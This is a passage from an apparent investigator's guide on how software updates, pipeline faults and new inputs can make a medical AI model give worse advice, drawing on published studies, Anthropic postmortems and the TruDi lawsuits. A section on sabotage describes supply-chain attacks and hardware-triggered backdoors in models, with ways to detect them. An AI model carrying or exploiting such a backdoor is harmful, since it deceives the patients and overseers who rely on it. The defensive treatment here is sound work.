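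In the examples Schlögl and colleagues published, scores from different machines differed by about a millionth. A difference that small changes the advice only if the patient's score is almost exactly at the cut-off. If a surgery model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, at most two patients in a million are that close. A hospital with 200 cases a month would see one changed recommendation in about two centuries. To make the predicted label depend on the machine, Schlögl and colleagues had to construct images right at the boundary. Even then, the label changed for 48% of the images with the simplest classifier and 3% with the most complex.

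*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) builds on this method, and *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. But the traces have limits as evidence. A network without convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, gave identical outputs on all nine machines, so a surgery model that uses tabular data may leave no trace. Rounding the logged scores to three decimals also erases the traces. Some libraries run short speed tests before a calculation to pick the fastest method, and *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes this as a reason the same input can give slightly different outputs on repeated runs. The investigator should therefore run a case several times on each machine before attributing a score to one of them.

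### Updates that flip decisions

Changes to how software prepares an image do more damage. The surgery model takes numbers as input, but one of them may come from software that measures the tumour on a scan, as in the London simulation. Scans and photographs are often compressed, and libraries use different shortcuts to turn them back into pixels and different formulas to shrink them to the size the network expects.

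*SysNoise* (2023) measured what happens when a network runs with different software from the software it was trained with. These are the results for ResNet-50, a common image classifier that started with an accuracy of 76.39% on everyday photographs:

| Change after training | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit | 0.00 |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.06 |
| Different colour conversion | 0.09 |
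| Different resizing method, on average | 0.75 |
| Different image decoder, on average | 0.98 |
| Different rounding of a layer's output size | 1.24 |
| All of them together | 3.95 |

The smallest network in the study lost almost 10 points in total. Changes can also make each other worse. The 8-bit numbers lowered ResNet-50's score by only 0.06 points alone, but by 1.09 points when added to the other changes, so a vendor who tests each change separately could underestimate the damage. The losses are net figures, so they understate how many answers changed. These percentages should not be applied to medical scans, which look quite different from photographs.

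A changed default is especially easy to miss because the hospital's own code stays the same. Pillow, a widely used Python image library, switched its default resizing method from "nearest" (copy the closest pixel) to "bicubic" (blend 16 nearby pixels) in version 7.0. *SysNoise* tested this pair. A network trained with the old method lost 0.4 points when run with the new one, while a network trained with the new method lost 3.8 points when run with the old one. An engineer who rolls back a library to be safe could therefore do more harm than the update.

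A model can malfunction when a different version of a library loads its file, because that version may need a setting the file doesn't contain or read an existing one differently. *Scalpel* (2025), a study of AI software for cars, found that converting models from one framework to another produced mismatched parameters, which led to inconsistent or invalid outputs. Scikit-learn prints a warning when it loads a model saved under a different version, so the investigator should search the logs for that warning, although engineers often switch such warnings off.

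Lower precision is usually harmless, as the table shows, unless a number is too large for the format. The largest value a standard 16-bit number can hold is 65,504. A normal platelet count is around 250,000 per microlitre of blood, so a pipeline that passes the raw count in 16 bits turns it into infinity. Later steps may turn infinity into NaN ("not a number"). Suppose the final rule is "if the score is below 0.5, observe; otherwise, operate". If the score is NaN, the test "below 0.5" is false, so the program recommends surgery. Of the numerical faults in deep-learning libraries collected in *DeepStability* (2022), 47% involved numbers too large for their format and 34% involved a loss of precision.

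The serving software, which runs a model for many users at once, can change the model's answers too. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 silent errors in two popular serving programs for language models. The most common symptom, seen in about 44% of the errors, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard tests. About 19% of the errors came from numerical precision rather than a mistake in the program's logic.

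In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a medical language model 48,622 exam questions twice, once in an ordinary set-up and once with the work split between two graphics processors. The weights, questions and settings were the same, but 25.5% of the outputs differed. A language model writes one word at a time, and a tiny difference that changes an early word can change everything after it, so the figure is a poor guide to how a classifier that picks one of three treatments would behave. The figure also doesn't show that either set-up gave worse answers, and comparing two runs on the same set-up would make it more informative.

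To find where such differences arise, the team also recorded the output of every layer in both set-ups and looked for layers where the gap between the two suddenly grew. Running only those layers at higher precision reduced disagreements from 56% to 21% on average, on medical images that the team had altered slightly to provoke disagreements. An investigator with both environments could use the same comparison to find the operation that an update changed.

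### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Few organisations publish a full account of an ordinary change that made a model worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how its language model, Claude, gave worse answers in August and September 2025 because of three faults in the surrounding software:

| Fault | Symptom | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short conversations went to servers set up for very long ones | Worse answers | 5 August | 4 September, with the rollout continuing after 16 September |
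| Wrong configuration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August | 2 September |
| A compiler fault, also on TPUs | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

The first fault began on 5 August and affected only 0.8% of requests to one model. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which sent many more conversations to the wrong servers. At the worst hour, two days later, the fault affected 16% of requests. An investigator using a cumulative-sum chart of the errors might therefore have dated the fault to 29 August. A hospital investigator who finds a harmless-looking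 change at the start of a jump in errors should check whether it made an older fault more visible.

Engineers had noticed the compiler fault in December 2024 and added a workaround. A compiler turns a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. Claude calculated the probabilities of possible next words in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two parts of the program could then produce different results for which word was most probable, and that word sometimes disappeared. In August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

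Anthropic's usual tests missed all three faults. The company ran benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its scores hardly moved. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults also caused different symptoms on different machines, which made the complaints look random. Complaints led the company to investigate in late August, and specific examples from users helped it isolate the causes. The initial fix for the first fault came 30 days after the fault appeared. The *Model output quality* (2025) incident log shows that the company declared the incident resolved on 17 September.

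The compiler fault appeared only for some batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processes together), and it could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. If the live surgery system processes 32 patients together and the investigator replays them one at a time with debugging on, a similar fault may not appear. The replay should therefore copy the live batch size and hardware as well as the software versions.

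### The same problem in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces another decline to three changes in the company's programming tool. The underlying model service was unaffected. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, then reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A fault cleared the reasoning at every turn instead, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later.

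The memory fault had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause. The instruction about short answers had also passed weeks of testing. Engineers found the problem by removing lines from the instructions and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic also had two of its models review the code changes behind the memory fault. The newer model found the fault when it had all the relevant code, but the older one didn't. Hospital investigators can easily have a model review each change to a feature pipeline, although a review that finds nothing wouldn't rule out a fault.

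An outside user had meanwhile found evidence of the decline in her own session files. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of them and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The company's account doesn't confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms in the two accounts match closely. A hospital that buys its surgery model as a service could gather the same kind of evidence from its prediction log, even if the vendor's tests show nothing wrong.

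### When 1.2 becomes 12

A fault in the feature pipeline can do much more damage than a rounding difference, because the model then does a correct calculation on the wrong patient description. Suppose a simple surgery model uses only tumour size in centimetres, x, and calculates the probability that surgery is right as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 2x))

The model recommends surgery when p is above 0.5, which happens when the tumour is larger than 2 cm. For a 1.2 cm tumour, p = 0.17 and the model recommends observation. Then the radiology department updates its software, which now exports sizes in millimetres, so the same tumour is exported as 12. The model treats this as 12 cm, calculates p = 0.999999998 and recommends surgery.

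Nothing crashes, because 12 is a valid number. The model file still matches its approved hash. The radiology record is correct, since the tumour measures 12 mm.

If every record switched to millimetres, every tumour over 2 mm would lead to surgery, and somebody would notice within a day. The hospital's surgery rate rose only from 30% to 48%, which fits a switch affecting about 26% of patients, such as those from one scanning centre (74% × 30% + 26% × 100% ≈ 48%).

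A probability so close to 1 might look odd to a clinician. The mistake would be harder to notice with a model made of decision trees. If its largest cut-off is 3 cm, it treats a 12 cm tumour exactly like a 3.5 cm one and returns an ordinary score. A range check would catch only some of these errors. It could reject 12 cm, which is most of the width of a human head, but a 4 mm tumour would be read as 4 cm, which is a possible size.

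The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If a model expects millimetres and receives centimetres, it will read every tumour as a tenth of its real size and recommend observation. Patients may not come to harm for years, and surgeons have fewer needless operations to question.

### Other pipeline faults

**Remapped codes.** Hospitals use codes for diagnoses and laboratory tests, and sometimes replace the whole set. When American hospitals moved to a new diagnosis system in October 2015, the code for a benign tumour of a cranial nerve changed from 225.1 to D33.3. A pipeline that still looks for 225.1 misses patients recorded under the new code, and it doesn't report an error because a record without that diagnosis is valid.

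If a new pipeline fills blank test results with zero, a patient who missed her hearing appointment will appear to have normal hearing on one test and no useful hearing on another. A hearing threshold of 0 decibels on a tone test means normal hearing, but a score of 0% on a word-recognition test means the patient understood nothing. The model may have learned that patients with no useful hearing have less to lose from surgery, and so recommend an operation.

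A pipeline change can make data arrive too late for the model to use. Suppose the model runs at 6 a.m. and the latest scan measurements used to arrive at midnight. After a change to the database schedule, they arrive at noon, so the model uses last year's measurement or a blank. By the time an investigator looks, the new measurement is in the record, and rerunning the model on that record gives good advice. To find the fault, she needs the inputs the system logged when it ran, or a record of when each value reached the database.

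### Evidence from two hospitals

*Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest measurement of how a change in record system affects a model. It used records of 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. In 2008 the hospital replaced its record software, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for instance, changed from 211 to 220045. The team trained models to predict death in intensive care, retraining them for each year on all earlier records and testing them on that year's patients.

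With the raw codes, the AUROC of a model made of decision trees fell by up to 0.29. After experts grouped the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both heart-rate codes counted as heart rate, the largest fall was 0.06. Most of the damage therefore came from the change in codes. Nearly every measurement lost its old code at once, so remapping a single laboratory test would probably do much less damage.

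Nestor and colleagues also showed that a common test hides the problem. When they shuffled records from all years together before splitting them into training and test sets, the same type of model appeared to reach an AUROC of 0.82 on the raw codes. Its average AUROC on patients from later years was 0.76. If a vendor validates a surgery model on shuffled records, the result is weak evidence of how the model will perform after the hospital's next software change.

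In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021), Ötles, Oh and colleagues separated the effect of the pipeline from the effect of time. Their model predicted which patients at the University of Michigan's hospital would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection. It ran on live data for a year from July 2020, without showing its results to clinicians. The team later extracted the same 26,864 hospital stays from the research database, where records arrive a day to a week later and go through more processing. Because the model and the patients were identical, any difference came from the data pipelines.

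The AUROC was 0.783 with the research data and 0.767 with the live data. This difference of 0.016 was not statistically significant, so the pipeline did little measurable harm overall. The difference was still larger than the effect of a year's change in patients and practice, which slightly improved the AUROC. The predicted probabilities also became less accurate, but most of that decline came from the passage of time.

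The overall figure hid some large errors. For 46 patients, the two pipelines' risk scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 41 of those cases, the live pipeline had failed on many days of the patient's stay. A feed of admission data ran late from mid-December to February. Investigators starting from average accuracy would have found almost nothing, but examining these 46 patients would have led them quickly to the late feed.

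### Finding the fault

The investigator starts by comparing package lists from before and after the change. In Python, the command `pip freeze` prints the name and version of every installed package, including dependencies. A line that changes from `Pillow==6.2.2` to `Pillow==7.0.0` is a specific lead. The list leaves out graphics drivers, compilers, environment settings and the processor, so two identical lists don't prove that the environments were the same.

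She then rebuilds the old environment for the replay test. The best source is the preserved container image, because a package list only works if she can still download every old version.

If the pipeline is responsible, the investigator can narrow the fault to one feature with the method Ötles and colleagues used. They replaced one group of features at a time in the live data with the research version and measured the AUROC again. Replacing the medication history raised it from 0.769 to 0.787, more than replacing any other group did. At the invented hospital, she could run both pipelines on the 500 raw cases, then put only the old tumour sizes into the new data. If surgery recommendations fall from 240 to 154, tumour size explains nearly the whole problem. The ratio of new to old values may identify the mistake. A ratio of exactly 10 suggests a switch from centimetres to millimetres, and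 a ratio of about 18 for blood sugar suggests a switch from millimoles per litre to milligrams per decilitre.

If the old pipeline no longer exists, she can compare the logged features from before and after the change. Each fault tends to leave its own pattern, as these invented figures show:

| Measurement | Before | After | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tumour size | 1.6 | 5.3 | A quarter of the sizes are in millimetres |
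| Blank hearing tests | 12% | 0% | The pipeline fills blanks with a number |
| Hearing tests of exactly zero | 1% | 13% | That number is zero |
| Patients with diagnosis code 225.1 | 70% | 0% | The hospital changed its codes |
| Typical age of the latest scan | 3 days | 190 days | New scans arrive too late |

When the share of blanks falls, as in the second row, she should always check what replaced them, because the drop can be mistaken for better record-keeping. She should also plot the values, since averages alone can mislead. Tumour sizes in mixed units form two separate humps, while a real rise in tumour size shifts or stretches a single hump.

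Small changes need a statistical test. Suppose the share of blank values for one feature rises from 4% to 12%, with 200 cases in each period. The difference is about 2.9 standard errors, which looks convincing, but if the investigator checked 40 features, she needs about 3.2 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%. With 400 cases in each period, the same rise would be 4.2 standard errors and would exceed that threshold. A change that passes the test still may not be a fault. After a similar correction for multiple comparisons, Ötles and colleagues found that 116 of 8,070 features had changed between two successive years of data from the same research pipeline. The first year included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, so changes in care may explain some of the differences.

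She also needs to know whether the problem existed before the update. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a software rollout that stopped automatically because too many machines had failed to restart properly. The machines had already been stuck for hours, and the restart only revealed it, but the engineers first assumed that their update had broken them. If 12% of hearing tests were already blank in January, an update in March didn't cause those blanks.

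Even if no old data survives, experts may be able to trace the fault to the pipeline. Edwards and colleagues advise investigators to re-examine the data input and feature extraction if computed explanations of the model's decisions make no medical sense. For example, if the explanation were "surgery because the tumour measures 12 cm" but the patient's scan showed a small tumour, that would quickly confirm a pipeline fault.

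### Sabotage that looks like an update

Somebody who wants to harm patients could cause any of these faults deliberately. For example, an attacker could take over a package maintainer's account, or upload a package under a name that the hospital's system will download by mistake. The next routine update would then install the harmful code. In December 2022, some people who installed a test version of PyTorch received a malicious package called `torchtriton`, which stole data from their machines. The attacker had uploaded it to the main public repository under the same name as a genuine PyTorch component, and the installer gave the public copy priority.

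A more patient attacker spent about two years becoming a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression tool found on many Linux systems, and added a backdoor in early 2024. Part of the harmful code was in the download files but not in the public source code. An engineer found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins had slowed by about half a second. Like the makers of the fake models on Hugging Face, this attacker wanted to get data or access to computers, not to alter medical advice.

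To check for a compromised package, the investigator compares hashes of the installed files with those of an official copy of the same version. If they differ, somebody may have altered the package on the hospital's machine or sent the hospital an altered copy. If they match, the whole release may still be compromised, so she compares the official copy with the public source code. She should also ask whether other users have the same problem. An accidental bug in a popular library should affect many of them, while code that changes tumour sizes only when it finds this hospital's name must be deliberate.

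An attacker might also exploit a change of hardware. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* describes backdoors that depend on small numerical differences between processors. A model could pass its tests on one machine and give a harmful answer on another, making a server upgrade look like the cause. The investigator can run the harmed patients' cases on both machines and check the exact scores. Ordinary patients almost never score within a millionth of the cut-off, so coincidence is unlikely if several harmed patients do and their advice changes with the processor.

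The simplest sabotage needs no special skill. An employee with access to the feature pipeline could change one line so that the model recommends harmful surgery, and describe the change as "fix tumour units". To test that description, the investigator first checks whether the radiology department changed its units around that date. The change had no obvious purpose if the units stayed the same, but if they did change, the employee may have made a mistake while responding to a real problem.

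The investigator can learn more from the scope of a change than from its description. A real unit correction should apply to every size from the same source. One that affects only patients over 75, or only one surgeon's patients, needs a good explanation, as does a change that also removes the range check that would have caught it. But the removal can be innocent, since an engineer working at midnight may delete a check because an update keeps failing it. The investigator should look for messages from that night and see whether the engineer told anyone or later tried to restore the check.

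## Did a new feature make the model less accurate?

The last explanation on Edwards and colleagues' list is that new features made the model less accurate. Engineers who train models use "feature" to mean an input, such as the result of a hearing test, while companies often use it to mean something new their product can do, such as drawing a route on a scan. The investigator has to find out which kind was added, because the two kinds are tested differently.

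A model can't use a new input until somebody retrains it, so adding an input requires both a new model file and new pipeline code. The investigator therefore has to swap them together in the replay test. A new product function may change only what the surgeon sees on the screen, without changing the model file.

### Inputs that are noisy or missing in use

Suppose engineers add the tumour's growth in millimetres a year, and the retrained model recommends surgery when growth exceeds 2 mm a year. Each size measurement has a standard error of 1 mm, so the difference between two measurements has a standard error of √2, or about 1.4 mm. Patients in the training data had scans two years apart, so the standard error in yearly growth is half that, about 0.7 mm. If errors follow a bell curve, a tumour that isn't growing will appear to exceed the 2 mm limit in about 1 in 430 cases.

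In the clinic, doctors repeat the scan after six months, so the error in yearly growth is now 2.8 mm, and nearly one stable tumour in four appears to be growing fast enough for surgery. The pipeline's arithmetic is correct and every value is plausible, so to find the problem, the investigator has to compare the time between scans in the training data with the time between scans in the clinic.

Other patients have had only one scan, so their growth rate is blank. The old version used tumour size and hearing for every patient, but the new one may depend so heavily on growth rate that it is less accurate than the old version for these patients. Comparing the two versions' accuracy separately for patients with and without a growth rate would show whether this is happening.

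### Inputs that give away the answer

Leakage means that the training data contains information the model won't have when it makes real recommendations. Suppose the engineers add a field called "surgical consult ordered", which staff fill in only after the treatment team has decided. Of 1,000 past patients, 300 had surgery. The field is marked "yes" for 285 of them and for 14 of the other 700.

A model that recommends surgery whenever the field is "yes" would match the doctors' decision for 285 + 686 = 971 patients, or 97%. It would do equally well on a test set from the same database, because those records contain the same clue. In live use, the model runs before anyone has decided, when the field is blank for every patient. It then recommends surgery for nobody, so its accuracy falls to 70% and it misses all 300 patients who need an operation.

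A real model would combine the field with other inputs and fail less completely. This kind of leakage also tends to lower the surgery rate, so it wouldn't by itself explain the invented hospital's rise from 30% to 48%. It could explain the rise if staff began filling in the field earlier, for instance because a new referral form automatically ordered a consult for every patient from one large clinic.

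The best test is to compare when staff filled in the field with when the team chose the treatment in each training record. A field usually filled in after the treatment was chosen should not be an input to the model. If the database keeps only the time of the latest edit, the investigator can check whether test accuracy rose suddenly after one new input, say from 88% to 97%, and whether that gain disappeared in live use.

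Experienced researchers make this mistake too. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023) lists 294 affected papers from 17 fields. A widely used commercial model for predicting sepsis had a related problem. In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues found that it did little better than chance when they counted only the predictions it made before clinicians had recognised the illness. Like the sepsis model that learned from lactate orders, the commercial model seems to have relied partly on what doctors had already begun to do.

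### A better average and a worse group

An input can be accurate, complete and available in time, and still harm some patients. Suppose the engineers add a hearing test of the affected ear. In younger patients, poor hearing usually means that the tumour is damaging the nerve. Many older patients have lost hearing simply with age, and the model mistakes this for damage from the tumour. These are invented results on 1,000 test cases:

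| Patients | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 800 | 104 (13%) | 48 (6%) |
| 75 and over | 200 | 16 (8%) | 32 (16%) |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 80 (8%) |

Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 92%, but errors among elderly patients double. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would approve the new version.

To see whether chance could explain the doubling, the investigator counts the elderly patients for whom only one of the two versions is right. Suppose the new version corrects 6 of the old errors and makes 22 new ones. If both versions were equally good, these 28 changes should split about evenly. The difference of 16 is about three times its standard error (√28, or about 5.3), which is strong evidence of harm unless she checked many groups before finding this one.

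Poisoning aimed at elderly patients could produce the same table. In that case, correcting the false labels should remove the harm, but removing the hearing test might not.

### Why an update breaks cases the old version got right

Retraining adjusts the whole model rather than just adding a rule to the old one. It changes the weights to reduce total errors, so it can introduce a mistake on one patient while correcting two others. Across all 1,000 cases, the new version might fix 90 errors and introduce 50, which makes it more accurate overall but gives bad advice to 50 patients whom the old model would have advised well.

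*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, defines an update's backward compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, the old version was right 880 times and the new one is right on 830 of those cases, so compatibility is 94%. The researchers tested updates on data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. Models retrained on more data became more accurate but also failed on cases that the earlier models got right.

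The new errors matter more when people have learned how the old model behaves. In the team's experiments, participants learned when to trust a simulated AI adviser. An update that caused errors where participants didn't expect them could make the person and the AI perform worse together, even though the AI had improved. A surgeon who has spent a year learning that the model is reliable for patients over 75 faces much the same problem if an update makes it less reliable for those patients.

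Bansal and colleagues also proposed a remedy, which is to penalise new errors during training:

Loss = Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f_new(xᵢ)) + λ Σ_C ℓ(yᵢ, f_new(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a patient's features, yᵢ is the right treatment, f_new is the new model, and ℓ measures its error. The second sum covers only the set C of patients for whom the old model was right, and λ sets how much extra weight those errors get. With λ at zero, this is ordinary training. By raising λ, the team could often preserve many more of the old model's correct answers with a small loss of accuracy. A very high λ would defeat the purpose of updating, because it would prevent real improvements in order to keep answers that the old model may have got right by luck.

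Megha Srivastava and colleagues reported in 2020 that noise in the training data can make an update less compatible with the old model, which is another reason to be wary of an unreliable new input. But the input may not have caused all 50 new errors, because retraining the old design with a different random starting point also changes some answers. If that alone causes 30 new errors, the hearing test may be responsible for only about 20.

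### TruDi: a new function in the operating room

The best-known case in which people blame an added AI function for surgical injuries involves the TruDi Navigation System, which tracks instruments during sinus surgery. A pad produces a magnetic field, a sensor in the instrument's tip detects it, and the system shows the tip's position on the patient's scan. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

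The Reuters investigation reprinted by Tuoi Tre News compared the reports the FDA received before and after AI was added to the system. In about three years without AI, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had given surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull.

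Two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. Both sued in Texas. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon in June 2022. Fernihough, whose operation was in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market after the same surgeon had warned of unresolved problems. Her suit also alleges that the company set a goal of "only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". Reuters could not verify the suits' allegations or establish whether the surgeon gave the warning.

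Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence connecting TruDi or its AI with any injury.

The 80% figure means little unless we know what the company measured. An 80% overlap between the software's outline of a small structure and an expert's can be a respectable result, but showing the instrument in the right place only 80% of the time is dangerous. The FDA application summary reprinted by Innolitics gives the system's specification for position as a root-mean-square error of 2 mm, not a percentage.

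An investigator would also need a plausible explanation of how the new function caused the injury. The path calculation and the magnetic tracking are separate functions, so a mistake in the suggested path wouldn't necessarily change where the instrument appears on the screen. But functions in the same product can share code, and a change to one can break another.

There is good evidence that a software update caused a position error in TruDi. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes a fault in version 2.3.1, which showed the tip of a curette (a scraping instrument) in the wrong place. The agency lists the cause as "Software Design Change", and Acclarent told customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2. The record doesn't mention AI, and it concerns curettes, whereas both lawsuits arose from operations in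 which the surgeon used a balloon to widen the sinuses.

### What the rise in reports can't show

Reports rose from about 2.7 a year (eight in three years) to 25 a year (100 in four years), roughly a ninefold increase. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often in the later period, the number of reports per operation didn't change. That much growth is possible for a product that had been on sale for only three years, and FDA reports don't show how often surgeons used it.

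The reports are also unconfirmed, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The recalls and lawsuits may have prompted more people to report. The law firm Morgan & Morgan advertises for TruDi patients in *Dangerous Medical Device Recall*, which could bring in more complaints. The advertisement lists the 2023 software recall's number with an October 2025 date, so an investigator should take recall dates from the FDA's records.

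Other faults in the equipment could have produced the same kind of injury. Acclarent announced the AI functions in October 2021. On 12 November it began recalling 1,543 suction instruments because it had calibrated them incorrectly, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021). The notice warned that a surgeon who missed the error could damage the carotid artery. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0420-2026* (2025) attributes inaccurate positions to combining certain versions of an adapter with certain versions of the tracker attached to the patient. Neither notice mentions AI, and both concern the physical equipment.

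The before-and-after count justifies an investigation but is weak evidence that AI caused the injuries. A better comparison would use the number of incidents per operation for each software version. If hospitals installed the update at different times, the investigator could also compare hospitals with and without it in the same months. A similar rise at hospitals still running the old software would suggest a cause other than the update.

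### The fight over the change records

Before she sued, Ralph tried to find out what had changed. She asked a Texas court to make Acclarent answer questions under oath and hand over documents, including records of how the company had decided to add AI. Her petition left open whether the surgeon was negligent, the doctor monitoring her nerves was negligent, or the device was defective. The trial court granted her request.

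Walker (2024) explains in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* that the appeals court reversed that order on 7 June 2024 because Ralph had not shown that the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on it. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement identifying the supplier of the AI component and saying whether the FDA had approved the addition, but Ralph's lawyer considered that inadequate. Two years after the operation, her lawyer was still asking who had redesigned the software, and the deadline for suing was two weeks away.

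Both patients' suits were continuing in February 2026, and a court order kept some of the evidence from the public. That month, a federal judge in Fort Worth told the parties in a suit over AI-guided surgery to try to settle an evidence dispute themselves, according to Mealey's *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns* (2026). The summary doesn't name the parties, but the court and the description match Fernihough's case.

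In its report for the quarter to June 2026, Integra LifeSciences (2026) describes several legal disputes in detail but doesn't name a TruDi suit among them. Management expects that the company's legal actions will either be covered by insurance or other indemnities or have no material effect on its financial condition. This is an estimate of the cost to a large company, so it is almost no evidence of whether the patients are right.

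### What the records should contain

American quality rules require a device maker to document, test and approve a design change before releasing it. If a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker generally needs a new FDA clearance. If the maker decides it doesn't need one, it should keep a written explanation. An investigator should ask for that explanation early, because it records what the company, before anyone was hurt, thought the change could do.

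The public file may contain much less. The summary reprinted by Innolitics covers version 3 of TruDi, which the FDA cleared in July 2023. The changes it lists from version 2 include 3D visualisation of the path to the target and manual editing of the anatomy's outlines, but it doesn't mention machine learning. The tests compared tracked positions with those of a precise robot and simulated use of the system. In simulated use, the average error was 1.2 mm, compared with 1.1 mm for version 2. The FDA required no clinical data. An outsider can't learn from this summary how adding AI in 2021 changed the system.

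A predetermined change control plan could leave a better record. It lets a maker get the FDA's approval for specified changes in advance, then make them without a new application each time. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. According to FDA guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks.

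A plan for the surgery model might allow the vendor to add a hearing test if overall accuracy doesn't fall and the error rate rises by no more than three percentage points in any age group. The version in the table would fail the second condition, because the error rate among patients over 75 rises by eight points. The investigator can ask whether the vendor checked these conditions, what it found, and who approved the release. If the plan had required only better overall accuracy, the vendor could have followed it and still harmed the same patients.

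Plans are optional, and a hospital that built its own model may never have submitted it to the FDA. The hospital should still keep the training data and code, the reason for each new input, its source, when it becomes available, and the test results for each group of patients.

### Retraining without the new input

With those records, the investigator can retrain the new version on the same data but leave out the hearing test. She should keep every other setting the same and, as a control, repeat the process with an unrelated input removed. The results might be:

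| Version | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors in 200 patients aged 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 120 | 16 |
| New version | 80 | 32 |
| New version retrained without the hearing test | 114 | 18 |
| New version retrained without an unrelated input | 82 | 31 |

Without the hearing test, errors among the elderly fall from 32 to 18, so the test accounts for most of the harm. It also accounts for most of the overall improvement, so the hospital might keep the test but measure the difference between the two ears, which ordinary ageing should affect less. If errors among the elderly had stayed near 32, she would look next at the newer training data or the training settings. As in the poisoning test, she should repeat each retraining several times.

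Blanking out the hearing test in the finished model isn't enough. That model learned to depend on the test, so it may do badly without it even if adding it was a good idea.

Removing a leaked input can also have no effect. If "surgical consult ordered" leaks the decision, "anaesthetic assessment booked" probably does too, and the retrained model may use that field instead. The investigator should check when each input was recorded and remove all the late ones together.

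If the vendor won't share the training data, the hospital can still rerun stored cases with only the new input changed and see how the advice changes. This shows how much the model uses the input, but not how a model trained without it would behave.

To test a product function in a system like TruDi, engineers could place instruments at known positions in an artificial head and check how accurately the display shows them with the AI function on, with it off, and with the older software. They should use the same instruments and tracker as in the operation, because a test with a correctly calibrated instrument would miss a fault like the one that led to Acclarent's 2021 recall.

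### When a mistake becomes negligence

An update can harm patients even if no one was negligent. In most legal systems, negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken in the same position. An investigator can supply the facts needed to judge this, mainly what the engineers knew, what they could easily have checked, and what they did after the first warning.

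American judges sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm (B < P × L). Suppose checking errors by age group costs $5,000 in staff time, and there is a 2% chance that an update will cause $2 million of harm that the check would have prevented. The expected harm is $40,000, so skipping the check looks negligent. Courts rarely have numbers this clear, but the comparison explains why it is hard to excuse skipping a cheap, well-known check.

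The consult field error is fairly hard to excuse if the timestamps were available, because checking them is quick and leakage is a familiar error. The noisy growth rate is easier to forgive at first, but less so if surgeons complain about stable tumours for three months and nobody investigates. If the vendor saw that errors among elderly patients had doubled and released the new version without telling hospitals, it made a deliberate choice. Releasing it may have been defensible, because it makes fewer errors overall, but that doesn't explain keeping the weakness from the surgeons who relied on it.

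The same distinction applies to TruDi. If Fernihough could prove that the company ignored a specific warning, that would probably be stronger evidence of negligence than the 80% goal. The suit that Mealey's describes also includes a strict product liability claim, which generally requires proof that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless.

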